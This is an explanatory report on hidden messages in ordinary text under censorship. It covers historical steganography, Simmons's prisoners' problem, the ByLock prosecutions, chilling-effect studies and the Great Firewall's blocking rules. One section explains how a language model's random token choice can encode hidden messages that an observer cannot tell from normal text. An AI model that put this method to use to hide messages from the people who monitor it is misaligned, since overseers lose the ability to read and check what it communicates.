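# Hidden messages in ordinary text: covert communication under censorship and surveillance

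## What is a hidden message, and how does it differ from an encrypted one?

Covert communication in text means hiding a message inside writing that looks harmless, so that whoever inspects the writing lets it pass. Greek authors described ways of doing this more than two thousand years ago, Russian satirists relied on it under the tsars, and spies used it in both world wars. People now do it online, where a government ministry or the company that runs a website may check every post. In this report, an *observer* is anyone who inspects messages and may block them or punish the sender.

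A well-hidden message gives an observer no reason to suspect that it exists. Encryption scrambles a text so that only someone with the right secret can read it, but an observer who sees the scrambled text knows that somebody has something to conceal.

A cable from the First World War makes a good exercise. It opens:

> Apparently neutral's protest is thoroughly discounted and ignored.

The message appears to be dull trade news, but the second letters of its first eight words spell PERSHING. The second letters of the remaining sixteen add SAILS FROM NY JUNE I, where the final I stands for the numeral 1. President Wilson had just put General John J. Pershing in charge of the American forces in Europe, and his port and date of departure would have been useful to a German submarine captain.

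The historian David Kahn, in *The CodeBreakers*, prints this cable beside another in which the first letters of the words spell the same message. He attributes both to the Germans and supposes that one served as a check on the other, but he does not name the sender. Later retellings are more confident. Krzyzanowski (2025), in *Hiding Communication*, university lecture slides that cite Kahn, credits the cable to "a German spy". The date in the cable was wrong. In the memoir that the North American Newspaper Alliance (1931) syndicated, Pershing wrote that he sailed on May 28, 1917. His party wore civilian clothes until they were aboard the steamship *Baltic* and left quietly in fog, but quartermasters in uniform rushed around New York so visibly that, in Pershing's view, they all but announced the departure. The cable illustrates the method well, but it is poor evidence that the method helped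 the Germans.

### Content, author, existence

Encryption hides the content of a message, anonymity hides its author, and steganography hides its existence. Steganography, from the Greek for "covered writing", means hiding a message by a fixed method so that an observer does not notice it. For example, the second letter of each word in an ordinary text can spell out the message.

A person can have any of these protections without the others. An encrypted email from an account in the sender's own name protects only the content. An unsigned leaflet on a wall protects the author's identity, but any passer-by can read it. Encryption doesn't hide the fact that two people are communicating. Ross Anderson notes in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that if a soldier exchanges encrypted messages with a hostile government, the people who intercept them can draw conclusions without reading them.

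Kurt Frederick Ludwig, who ran a German spy ring in New York early in the Second World War, hid both his messages and his identity, and lost the two protections separately. According to Kahn, Ludwig wrote what looked like business letters and added reports on British troops in Iceland and aircraft deliveries to England in an invisible ink made from pyramidon, a headache powder that most pharmacies sold. The steganography failed when British postal censors found the ink, but they still didn't know who the writer was, because the letters had no return address and were signed only "Joe K". Then another letter mentioned that "Phil" had died after a New York traffic accident on March 18. The FBI looked up the accident, discovered that the dead man was a German named Ulrich von der Osten, and identified Ludwig as the writer. If Ludwig had enciphered the reports before writing them in ink, the censors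 who found them would still have had to break the cipher.

Ludwig's visible text also had a second meaning, which required no secret ink. When he complained that "order 5" was too large for his limited facilities, he meant that he had too few agents and too little money to carry out the instructions in Berlin's communication number 5.

### Coded language, steganography and circumvention tools

Coded language uses words with a second meaning that a group understands by custom, with no algorithm or secret key. In Kahn's example, one criminal tells another that "Joe went to the hospital" to mean that the police have arrested Joe. Chinese internet users do something similar when they replace a banned word with a harmless one that sounds like it.

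The best-known literary tradition of this sort comes from nineteenth-century Russia. Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin, a satirist whom the tsarist censors watched with particular care, wrote about the ills of Russian society through allegory and hints. He called this style "Aesopian", after the Greek teller of animal fables. In one of his tales a gudgeon, a small river fish, lives to old age by trembling in its hole and never going anywhere. Readers understood that the gudgeon stood for educated Russians who kept quiet to stay safe. A censor could understand this too, but the author could answer that he had written a story about a fish. This is *deniability*, the sender's ability to give a believable innocent explanation when questioned. Soviet writers, in Russian and the country's other languages, continued to write this way for the same reason.

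Saltykov-Shchedrin's readers needed no prior arrangement with him, so thousands of strangers could understand his second meaning. But the censor grew up in the same culture and may understand it just as well. Coded language of this kind is also vague. It can convey that the powerful are fools, but a fable about a fish cannot convey a port and a sailing date unless writer and reader have arranged something in advance. Steganography requires such an arrangement, but it can carry any message.

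Some cases fall near the border. During the First World War, two German agents in Britain, Haicke Janssen and Wilhelm Roos, posed as Dutch businessmen and wired home orders for cigars. An order of 5,000 Coronas for Newcastle meant that five cruisers lay in the port. As in coded language, ordinary words carried a second meaning, but the meanings came from a private list rather than custom, and such a list is very close to a secret key. Kahn calls everything from a passing allusion to a full list of this kind "jargon code". That seems sensible for a historian, but the difference between custom and a list matters more for judging how an observer might uncover a message. A British censor became suspicious of the demand for cigars on the English coast, and a firing squad shot both men at the Tower of London on July 30, 1915.

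Circumvention tools, by contrast, help people reach blocked sites. If a government blocks a foreign news site, a reader can use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends an encrypted request to a server abroad. The server fetches the page and passes it back, and the local network operator sees only traffic to and from that server. A VPN does not hide posts on a domestic website from a censor who reads them there, because the words arrive exactly as the person typed them. An ordinary VPN also does not conceal its own use. Many VPN connections have a recognisable pattern, so a government can block them or penalise their users.

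### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the standard puzzle of hidden communication in 1983. Two accomplices are held in widely separated cells and can communicate only through letters carried by trustees who work for the warden. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered one as genuine. He also expects the pair to plan an escape, so he permits only letters that he can read in full and that look innocent. The prisoners accept these terms on condition that each can check that a letter really comes from the other. They must then agree on an escape plan in letters that the warden reads.

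Simmons had arms control in mind. According to Anderson, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify treaties. The sensors were supposed to report facts such as the number of missiles, but not their location. Each country therefore had to work out how the other might hide forbidden facts in the permitted reports.

Anderson retells the puzzle in a simpler form, with the characters the field has adopted. Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver, and Willy, the warden, is the observer. If Willy sees anything encrypted, he puts both Alice and Bob in solitary confinement. *Cover text* is ordinary text that doesn't make Willy suspicious, such as a letter about the weather and the family. *Stegotext* is the finished letter that carries the hidden message. Alice must produce stegotext that Willy takes for cover text.

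Whether a message stays hidden can depend on how much Willy knows. Kahn tells the story of a real prisoner, Sir John Trevanion, a Cavalier awaiting trial by Cromwell's forces in the 1600s, who received a letter that his jailers had already examined. By reading the third letter after each punctuation mark, he learned that a panel at the east end of the chapel would slide, and he escaped during vespers. His safety depended on the jailers not thinking to check those letters. The Pershing cable has the same weakness, since anyone who tries the second letters reads the whole message immediately, and the result is too neat to be an accident.

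Anderson assumes a better-informed warden. Willy knows the method, just as cryptographers assume that an enemy knows which cipher is in use, so the prisoners' safety has to come from a *key*, a secret that sender and receiver share and that lets the receiver recover the message. The paper includes a sketch of how Alice could use one. A program combines the key with each sentence of her letter and returns a single bit, 0 or 1, which Willy cannot predict without the key, even if he knows every detail of the program. Alice compares that bit with the next bit of her message. About half the time they match. When they don't, the program beeps and she rewrites the sentence until they do. Bob runs the program on the letter with the same key and reads off the bits.

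This method requires a much longer text. Five bits are enough to pick out a letter, since they allow 32 combinations. The hidden text in the Pershing cable has 24 letters and would need 120 bits, so at one bit per sentence Alice would have to write 120 sentences where the German sender needed 24 words. But her sentences can sound more natural. Kahn remarks that texts in which only certain letters count nearly always sound strained, as the reference to "suets" in the Pershing cable does. Anderson warns that if Alice adjusts her sentences with stock swaps, such as "can" for "is able", she must not change the frequency of these phrases so much that Willy notices.

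Under Anderson's working definition, a system is secure if Willy, without the key, cannot distinguish raw cover text from stegotext. This is a stricter requirement than for a cipher, which fails when the observer reads the message. Steganography fails as soon as the observer has good grounds to believe that a message is there, even if he never reads any of it. Its security also depends on how well Willy knows what ordinary letters look like, which the prisoners cannot control. Anderson warns that Willy's model of ordinary text may be better than Alice and Bob's.

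### Censorship, surveillance and moderation

Willy reads the letters, decides which may pass and hands out punishment, and the prisoners have nobody to complain to. Outside the puzzle, different bodies often hold these powers. Surveillance is monitoring and recording what people communicate. Censorship is a state's suppression of speech or writing, and the *state censor* is an observer who acts for a government, directly or through companies that it instructs. Moderation is a platform's enforcement of its own rules and the law on what users post.

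| | Who decides | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | A government body, or a company on its instructions | Blocking or deletion; in some countries also fines or prison | To the courts where they are independent; elsewhere often none |
| Surveillance | Police or intelligence services, sometimes with a judge's warrant | None in itself, though the record may lead to questioning or arrest | Difficult, since the person seldom learns of it |
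| Moderation | A company's staff and software | Removal of a post, reduced reach, loss of the account | Usually to the company; in the European Union also to outside dispute bodies |

Surveillance and censorship overlap in practice. During the Second World War, the United States Office of Censorship opened a million pieces of overseas mail a day, and its examiners cut out whatever might harm the war effort. If they suspected a hidden message but could not prove it, they were supposed to let the letter through unaltered. Kahn reports that they sometimes altered such letters anyway to destroy the suspected code.

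Censors often caught harmless people. According to Kahn, most of the wartime messages hidden in chosen letters of a text came from loyal Americans, especially servicemen who wanted to tell their families where they were. One young soldier tried to spell TUNIS by changing his father's middle initial in successive letters home, but he forgot to date them. They arrived out of order, and his parents searched the atlas for Nutsi. The censors still had reason to stop this, since a troop location is useful to the enemy whoever reveals it. By 1943 the Navy was warning sailors that using family codes could bring severe penalties.

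Online, moderation is hard to distinguish from censorship. A company that deletes a post under its own rule against threats is moderating. If a ministry orders it to delete posts about a protest, it is acting as a state censor. The user may see the same notice in both cases, and often cannot tell whether they risk losing their account or being visited by the police.

### How a language model writes

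Alice's method works because she can choose among several wordings for a sentence, and Willy has no reason to expect one over another. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, makes such choices constantly as it produces text.

The model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It has a fixed list of them, typically tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model estimates the probability that each token on the list comes next. The program around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

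The program usually picks the next token partly by chance. Suppose the text so far is "The parcel arrived on" and only four tokens have any real probability: "Monday" with 0.30, "Tuesday" with 0.25, "Friday" with 0.25 and "time" with 0.20. The program lays these end to end between 0 and 1, so "Monday" covers 0 to 0.30, "Tuesday" 0.30 to 0.55, "Friday" 0.55 to 0.80 and "time" 0.80 to 1. It then draws a random number in that range. If the number is 0.62, the next token is "Friday". Over many runs, each token comes up about as often as its probability indicates. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce differently worded answers. A setting called temperature makes the likely tokens more or less dominant, and at its lowest value the program always takes the most probable token.

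Some tokens are more predictable than others. After "The general sailed from New", nearly all the probability may be on "York", so the draw hardly matters. After "The parcel arrived on", the draw largely determines how the sentence continues. The random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so two people who run the same model on the same text with the same seed should get the same words, barring small differences between computers. Anyone who controls the draw can therefore choose among ordinary-looking sentences without rewriting them by hand as Alice did, which makes a language model useful for hiding messages.

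## Why do people hide messages instead of encrypting them or keeping silent?

A person with something risky to tell can keep silent, say it plainly, encrypt it, or hide it with coded language or steganography. Encryption protects the words best, but it does little for someone who mainly fears that an observer will notice them at all.

### Four choices compared

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob where a banned meeting will take place, and she would accept up to three months in prison to let him know. The observer checks messages after delivery, so Bob gets the news whatever happens to Alice. The figures here are invented.

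Announcing such a meeting carries a penalty of twelve months. If Alice writes plainly, the observer's filter picks out three messages in ten, so her expected penalty is 0.30 × 12 = 3.6 months. If she encrypts, he can read only one message in a hundred. But hardly anyone else in her town uses encryption, so he notices nine encrypted messages in ten, and the police detain each sender for five months on suspicion alone. Her expected penalty is 0.90 × (5 + 0.01 × 12), or about 4.6 months. If she hides the news in a letter about the weather, he notices one such letter in twenty. If he does, a court would treat the disguise as proof of intent and give her eighteen months, so her expected penalty is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 months.

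| Choice | Value of being heard | Chance of being noticed | Penalty if noticed | Expected penalty | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |
| Plain speech | 3 | 30% | 12 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Encryption | 3 | 90% | 5.1 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| Hiding | 3 | 5% | 18 | 0.9 | +2.1 |

*Values and penalties in months.*

Encryption cuts the chance that the observer reads Alice's message from 30 per cent to under 1 per cent, but it still leaves her worse off than if she had sent the message unencrypted.

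This result depends on the five months of detention. If the police held people for less than about 3.9 months, encryption would be better for Alice than plain speech. If everyone in town encrypted their family photographs, the police would have no reason to detain anybody for it. Alice's expected penalty would then drop to about a tenth of a month, and encryption would be better than hiding as well. So her choice depends mostly on how many harmless people use the same tool. If the observer learns to catch more than one hidden message in six, Alice is better off saying nothing.

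The table shows no drawback to silence, but some observers notice it. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, but if he took it down, he would lose his post as manager, and his children might lose their chance of higher education.

### How the Great Firewall treated random-looking traffic

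In *Meteor*, a paper on hiding messages in the output of language models, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) argue that encryption alone may suggest subversive intent where the authorities expect readable text. This gives people a motive to hide messages. The best measurements of how an observer treats unusual encryption come from China.

On November 6, 2021, people in China began to report that their circumvention tools had stopped working. Tools such as Shadowsocks and VMess encrypted every byte of a connection, including the first, so that the Great Firewall, China's national system for filtering internet traffic, would find no pattern to block. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, sent test data between computers in China and the United States for months and worked out what had changed. The Firewall looked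 at the first packet of data that a user's computer sent abroad, and let the connection continue if any of these held:

- The packet began like TLS, the encryption that browsers use for secure websites, or like HTTP, the older unencrypted web protocol.
- The first six bytes, or more than half of all the bytes, or more than 20 bytes in a row, were printable characters, which here means English letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.
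- The balance of 0s and 1s was clearly uneven. A byte has eight bits, and random data average four 1s per byte. The Firewall passed packets that averaged 3.4 or fewer, or 4.6 or more.

It blocked the rest, dropping whatever the same computer sent to the same service for the next two or three minutes. In one experiment used to work out these rules, the researchers sent each of the 256 possible bytes repeated a hundred times. Of the 70 bytes with exactly four 1s, 40 triggered a block, and the other 30 were all printable characters.

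The Firewall exempted connections that began with "GET" and a space, as ordinary web page requests do, but it did not exempt Chinese text. The researchers sent strings of 6 to 36 Chinese characters in two standard encodings, and the Firewall blocked them all.

Crude rules like these flag some innocent people's messages, which are called *false positives*. Wu and colleagues applied the rules to live traffic at the University of Colorado and flagged about 0.6 per cent of ordinary connections. Possibly to limit false positives, the Firewall applied the rules only to some foreign data centres where people often rent servers. It left alone 98 per cent of the 5.5 million addresses in the researchers' scan, and it blocked only about a quarter of the suspicious connections to the rest. Developers soon got past the rules by putting a few printable characters in front of the encrypted data, and tools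 with millions of users adopted this and similar fixes from January 2022.

The blocking ended on March 15, 2023, according to later slides by Wu and colleagues. It had begun two days before a major Communist Party meeting, and it ended two days after the close of the legislative session that gave Xi Jinping a third term as president. These dates suggest that politics set the timing, but they don't prove it. Pressure on encrypted tools continued in other forms. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) reports that China and Russia have blocked a wide range of such tools, apparently by the size, direction and timing of packets, and that randomised traffic stands out from ordinary traffic. Its system makes each server's traffic resemble that of one legitimate website. Against one known test, this cut the detection rate from over 85 per cent to about 3 per cent. Designers who once tried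 to make their traffic look random now try to make it look ordinary, which is the step from encryption to steganography.

Encryption is not suspicious in itself. At the university where the researchers ran their check, 89 per cent of the traffic passed because it matched TLS. The Firewall lets through large amounts of encrypted data every day because banks, shops and government offices depend on encryption. The traffic it blocked was encrypted in a way that few innocent people used.

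### ByLock and guilt by software

Using an encrypted app can have worse consequences than a blocked connection. In Türkiye, tens of thousands of people came under suspicion because of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that, according to the Turkish courts, only followers of the preacher Fetullah Gülen used. The government blamed Gülen's movement for the attempted coup of July 15, 2016, in which more than 250 people died. Months before the coup, the Turkish intelligence agency had gained access to ByLock's main server in Lithuania and obtained the internet addresses of people who had connected to it. The app's encryption did not protect those addresses, even if it protected the content of the messages.

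In September 2016, police arrested Yüksel Yalçınkaya, who had taught at a state school in Kayseri. He told them he had never heard of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The courts convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, and in *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that his alleged use of ByLock had been decisive in his conviction. The other evidence was his account at a bank linked to the Gülen movement and his membership of a trade union and an association.

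The Turkish argument has some basis, because using an app is evidence of belonging to an organisation if no one else uses it. But the offence also requires knowledge and intent, and the Strasbourg judges held that the Turkish courts had attached guilt to ByLock users in a "virtually automatic" manner, without establishing either in the individual case. The defence never received the raw data from the server, so it could not test whether the defendant had used the app at all. The court found that Türkiye had violated the ban on punishment without law by 11 votes to 6, the right to a fair trial by 16 to 1, and freedom of association unanimously, according to the press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023).

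The first vote was close because the judges disagreed over whether the Turkish courts had stretched the law or had only weighed evidence badly. According to the law blog Strasbourg Observers, this was only the 60th time the Court had found punishment without law, among more than 25,000 violations of all kinds. The judges called a reopened trial the most appropriate remedy, and the ruling did not acquit Yalçınkaya.

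The European Court of Human Rights then had about 8,500 similar applications waiting. In a later judgment, it found that 239 more people had had unfair trials, according to *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (Courthouse News, 2025). Three further rulings in September 2026 covered 947 applicants, according to *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (Haberler, a Turkish news site, 2026). Three years after the first judgment, the member of parliament quoted in that article was still asking for a law that would let these people have new trials.

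Chinese institutions have moved in a similar direction. *使用即违法* ("to use it is to break the law"; China Digital Times, 2026) compiles a timeline from posts on X by an account that publishes submissions from people in China. Since September 2026, universities have told students that using a VPN is illegal whatever the purpose. A county branch of the Communist Youth League wrote that the user commits the offence even without looking at anything. One vocational college ordered a system that lists cross-border visits by account and builds a profile of each user. In Zhejiang, a student reported being called in for questioning after using the campus network to open an English test's website and the Australian and New Zealand immigration sites, with no VPN installed. These reports are hard to verify individually, though several rest on public notices and tenders. In their weekly digest of November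 30, 2026, the site's editors concluded that control seems to be shifting from blocking to identifying and catching users.

Few people encrypt in China, as in Alice's town. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) estimates that only a few per cent of people in China use a VPN, based on leaked reports by Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company. The data come from 2023 in Xinjiang, the most heavily policed region, where the authorities have severely punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Geedge's systems let security agencies run searches on VPN users, and the company has supplied or piloted them in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*.

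### What encryption cannot do

Even if encryption were perfect, legal and universal, only people who already had the key could read an encrypted message. A dissident who wants to find others who agree must therefore speak where strangers can hear.

Even circumvention tools depend on coded language. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the Firewall. More than half used small commercial services called "airports", probably after the paper aeroplane in the Shadowsocks logo. The word is also useful on WeChat, a messaging app whose filters often catch "VPN" and "proxy". Customers need the coded word before they can buy the encrypted connection. One seller's payment page carried the name of a liquor and tobacco shop.

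Coded public speech also shows whose side the speaker is on while letting the speaker deny the hidden meaning, as Saltykov-Shchedrin's fable did. Someone whom the police find with an encrypted file can refuse to open it, and in some countries has a legal right to refuse, but has no innocent explanation for its contents. Users of commercial platforms also rely on the deniability of coded wording when they dodge moderation.

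Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, gave the best-known account of how writers hide forbidden views in published work in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1941). He imagined a historian in a totalitarian country who doubts the official line on religion and publishes an attack on the forbidden liberal view. To attack the view, the historian must first describe it. He does so in dull scholarly prose, except for three or four terse, lively sentences at the heart of the argument that make the forbidden case better than its supporters ever did. Most readers skim past them, but a thoughtful young reader stops and reads the passage again. Strauss thought the censor was at a disadvantage because he had to prove that an odd or clumsy passage was deliberate.

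The historian Quentin Skinner objected in 1969 that this theory cannot be refuted. If careful readers are defined as those who see the hidden doctrine, a reader's failure to see it can't count as evidence that it isn't there. The objection also matters to writers, because a censor who reads this way can find sedition in anything. Strauss took comfort in the censor's bearing the burden of proof, but that protects writers only where somebody enforces it, as the ByLock trials show.

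James Scott, a political scientist who had lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village, studied how peasants, slaves and servants spoke around those with power over them. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he called the polite exchanges between the weak and the powerful the "public transcript", and what each side says when the other is absent the "hidden transcript". He also described a large body of speech between the two, in which people disguise their meaning but speak in public, as in rumour, grumbling, songs and folk tales. Enslaved people in the American South could tell stories within the master's hearing about Brer Rabbit, who outwits the fox and the wolf. Scott thought much of the satisfaction came from saying such things in front of the powerful, which no private channel allows. The anthropologist Susan Gal argued in 1995 that Scott took talk behind the master's back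 to be people's true voice, when it too is a performance shaped by whoever is listening. A servant among other servants may feel pressure to sound more defiant than she is. If Gal is right, decoding a joke shows a researcher what was welcome in that company, but gives only weak evidence of what the teller believed.

The economist Timur Kuran explained why it matters whether people can see each other's discontent. He uses the term *preference falsification* for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions of 1989, he imagines a society of ten people, each with a threshold: the percentage of the population that must openly oppose the government before that person joins in. If the thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100, the first person protests alone, because 10 per cent is not enough to bring in anyone else, and the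 country looks calm. If the second person's threshold drops from 20 to 10, she joins, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting, although almost nobody's private opinion has changed. In this model, silence hides people's discontent from one another, while a coded joke that makes a whole theatre laugh gives each person there a rough idea of how many others share it.

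Critics point out that nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, so the model can explain a revolution afterwards but predicts very little. Kuran accepts this and argues that revolutions will therefore keep surprising us. Preference falsification is easier to measure. In a list experiment, researchers ask one group how many of several harmless statements they agree with, ask another group the same with one sensitive statement added, and compare the averages, so that no individual reveals an answer. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), estimated Putin's support in early 2015 at about 80 per cent, within ten points of what direct questions showed. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), found over 90 per cent support for the Communist Party with direct questions and between 50 and 70 per cent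 with lists. So falsification can be modest in one autocracy and large in another, and it is often wrong to assume that people who obey are secretly hostile.

### Does surveillance silence people?

Lawyers call it a *chilling effect* when people give up lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney counted monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, taken from a list of terms that the US government tracked on social media. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month before the revelations. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, and the rising trend turned downwards.

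Part of this drop of more than a quarter may have another cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have faded anyway. Penney's comparison sets of less sensitive articles showed no similar break, which is evidence against a general decline in Wikipedia's readership as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a decline in news coverage of terrorism.

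In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 American adults that the government may monitor what they do online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on the Islamic State. The reminder mainly made people less willing to comment or share if they believed that most Americans disagreed with them, and most of all if they thought the surveillance justified. The finding rests on subgroups of a small sample, and participants only said what they would do, which carried no risk.

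Newer studies look at how people behave where speech can lead to prison. Wang and Mayer, in *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2023), collected 7 million tweets by users in Hong Kong, where Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. Compared with a random control group, Hong Kong users were over a third more likely to delete or restrict their accounts and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. They also wrote less about subjects censored in mainland China. This is stronger evidence than a survey can give, but it measures fear of a harsh law, not of surveillance alone.

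Pan and Siegel analysed more than 300 million tweets in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020). They found that well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned stopped criticising it once they were free. But imprisoning them drew attention to their cause. Their followers criticised the government more, and some called for a change of regime.

These studies rely on counts of sensitive words, which cannot distinguish people who fell silent from people who switched to other words. Some of the apparent silence may be coded speech.

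### The same reasoning among spies, traffickers and extremists

Alice's reasons for hiding a message are the same whether or not her cause is good. In 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian agents who had lived for years as ordinary Americans. According to the criminal complaint, some of them exchanged messages with Moscow by hiding text inside pictures on public websites. Regular encrypted traffic with Russia would have been far riskier for a suburban couple than posting pictures online.

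Using a rare encryption tool can make someone a suspect, as drug traffickers learned. EncroChat sold modified encrypted phones, and about 60,000 people had one when French police broke into the network in 2020. Detectives elsewhere in Europe presumed that its customers were criminals, as Turkish prosecutors had with ByLock users. The detectives had better grounds, since investigators found large drug deals in the messages. Street dealers, like dissidents, also need strangers to be able to find them. The US Drug Enforcement Administration warned parents in 2021 that a snowflake emoji can be an offer of cocaine.

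Extremists use coded symbols to recognize one another without declaring their views openly. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Fellow believers understand it at once, but most other people don't. If asked, the writer can say it is a year of birth, which is plausible because the number often is one.

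## What can the observer see and do, and what does each response cost?

A neo-Nazi who says the number 88 is a year of birth may convince a stranger, but is less likely to convince an observer who can open the account and find forty contacts with the same number after their names. Designers of hidden channels therefore begin with a *threat model*, a list of assumptions about what the observer knows, wants and can see.

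### What the observer sees, knows and wants

Steganography protects a writer only against observers who read the content of her letters. Suppose Alice tells Bob about a banned meeting by hiding the news in a letter about the weather. An observer who reads the letter sees only a discussion of the weather. But the metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when, may show that she writes to the same nine people the day before every meeting. The company that runs her account knows her phone number and where she logs in from. Police who seize her phone can find the steganography program, the key and her drafts.

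Few observers have all of these abilities. Khattak, Elahi and colleagues (2016) surveyed 73 systems for getting past censorship and distinguished what a censor can watch from what it can control. A government may see that a citizen connects to a server abroad but have no power to shut the server down. A platform can read every post on its own site but can't search anyone's home, while the police can search homes but may need the platform to hand over posts. Observers who combine their information and powers are much harder to hide from.

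Anderson assumes that the warden knows the method and lacks only the key. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Provos and Honeyman (2001) illustrate the reason for it in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* with the old story of a general who tattooed a message on a slave's shaved head and sent him off once the hair had grown back. The trick might work once, but then the guards would shave everyone who passes. Kaptchuk and colleagues apply the principle to language models by assuming that the censor has the same model as the sender and receiver, so only the key is secret. Coded language does not meet this standard, because anyone who learns what a code word means can read every message that uses it. It works because many observers know less than the principle assumes.

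An observer may want to block messages, identify the people behind them, or deter others, and these aims conflict. Blocking a letter can warn its writer, so an observer who wants names may let it through and wait for the reply. *Civil Censorship* (1965), a US Army, Navy and Air Force manual for territory under American occupation or control, directed censors both to gather intelligence and to keep information from the enemy. A censor could pass a cable, delete parts of it, delay it, return it for correction, cancel it, suppress it or send it by another route. After deleting words, the censor also had to hide the original word count from the addressee, who might otherwise have noticed the gap.

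Secrecy also prevents people from testing which messages get through. According to Hansard (1943), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the minister Brendan Bracken defended a ban on telling senders whether their cables had arrived, arguing that knowing this would greatly help people evade wartime currency and trade rules. When a member named Stokes asked why he could not find out what had happened to his own cable, Bracken offered to try to get an exception from the Chief Censor.

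Modern censors can hide their work in the same way. Khattak and colleagues cite measurements from Iran that found two long periods between 2010 and 2013 when download speeds fell by 77 and 69 per cent. Users could not easily tell deliberate throttling from a bad network, so the censor had an innocent explanation too. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) suggests that the internet may have entered a stage in which covert control makes censorship hard for users to notice. But deterrence works only if people know that someone is watching, so the Chinese universities that told students any VPN use was illegal had a reason to say so publicly.

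### Reading, altering and forging

An observer who alters messages in transit can destroy a hidden message without finding it. During the First World War, cable censors sometimes replaced a word with a synonym in case the original was a signal. Futility Closet's *Followup* (2016) quotes a story about this that the trade magazine *American Printer* told in June 1917. A cable from Sweden to New York read "Father is dead", and a British censor, acting on a hunch, changed "dead" to "deceased". A cable soon came back asking "Is father dead or deceased?", which gave the censor good evidence that the choice of word mattered. The magazine gave no names, and the story is so neat that it may be a joke. Later writers have moved it to the Second World War.

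Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, mention postal censors who deleted lovers' X's from letters and shifted the hands of watches in shipments. They tried something similar on digital recordings of classical music, deleting or duplicating one sample in 500 at random. Their colleagues heard no difference, but the small shifts in timing were enough to make a typical program miss hidden data, because the data were no longer where the program looked.

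The mildest way to alter text is *normalising* it, which means removing double spaces, replacing lookalike characters and standardising punctuation. This takes little effort, hardly any honest writer minds, and it destroys messages hidden in spacing or odd characters. Paraphrasing every post also destroys messages that depend on the exact choice of words, but it damages contracts, poems and quotations. Coded language often survives paraphrasing. If "hospital" is code for arrest and software turns "Joe went to the hospital" into "Joe was admitted to hospital", his accomplice still learns that the police have him. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) finds that designers of steganography increasingly measure how often a hidden message comes through intact, including when someone substitutes, inserts or deletes words.

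An observer can forge messages to get information that reading alone would not provide. In 1586 Mary Queen of Scots was corresponding with men who planned to assassinate Elizabeth I. The English secret police had broken her cipher, and they added a postscript to one of her letters asking the chief conspirator for "the names and qualities of the six gentlemen" who would carry out the killing. Anderson and Petitcolas credit this postscript with giving the police the names. Online, an observer can pose as a user. In 2011, when a connection from China looked like traffic to Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which site, other computers in China tried to start a Tor connection with the same server. If the server answered as a Tor server would, the Great Firewall blocked it. Later tools stay silent until the caller proves it has a shared secret.

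Forging messages takes separate work for each target, and a clumsy attempt reveals to the group that someone is watching. The prisoners in Simmons's puzzle insisted on being able to check who had written each letter because the warden might forge one.

### From keyword lists to informants

An observer with millions of messages to check uses cheap methods to decide which ones deserve expensive attention. Imagine that a government has ordered a platform to remove all talk of a planned protest, and that five posts appear:

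- "Protest on the square, Friday at six."
- "Pr0test on the square, Friday at six."
- "Friday at six, let's stand on the square until they listen."
- "Lovely weather for a stroll on Friday." (The group uses "stroll" to mean the protest.)
- "Grandmother's tomatoes are doing well this year." (The key turns this into a time and place.)

A *keyword list* costs almost nothing to run. It catches the post that uses the plain word "protest" but misses the other four. It also catches posts by a man protesting his innocence and a journalist reporting on a protest abroad.

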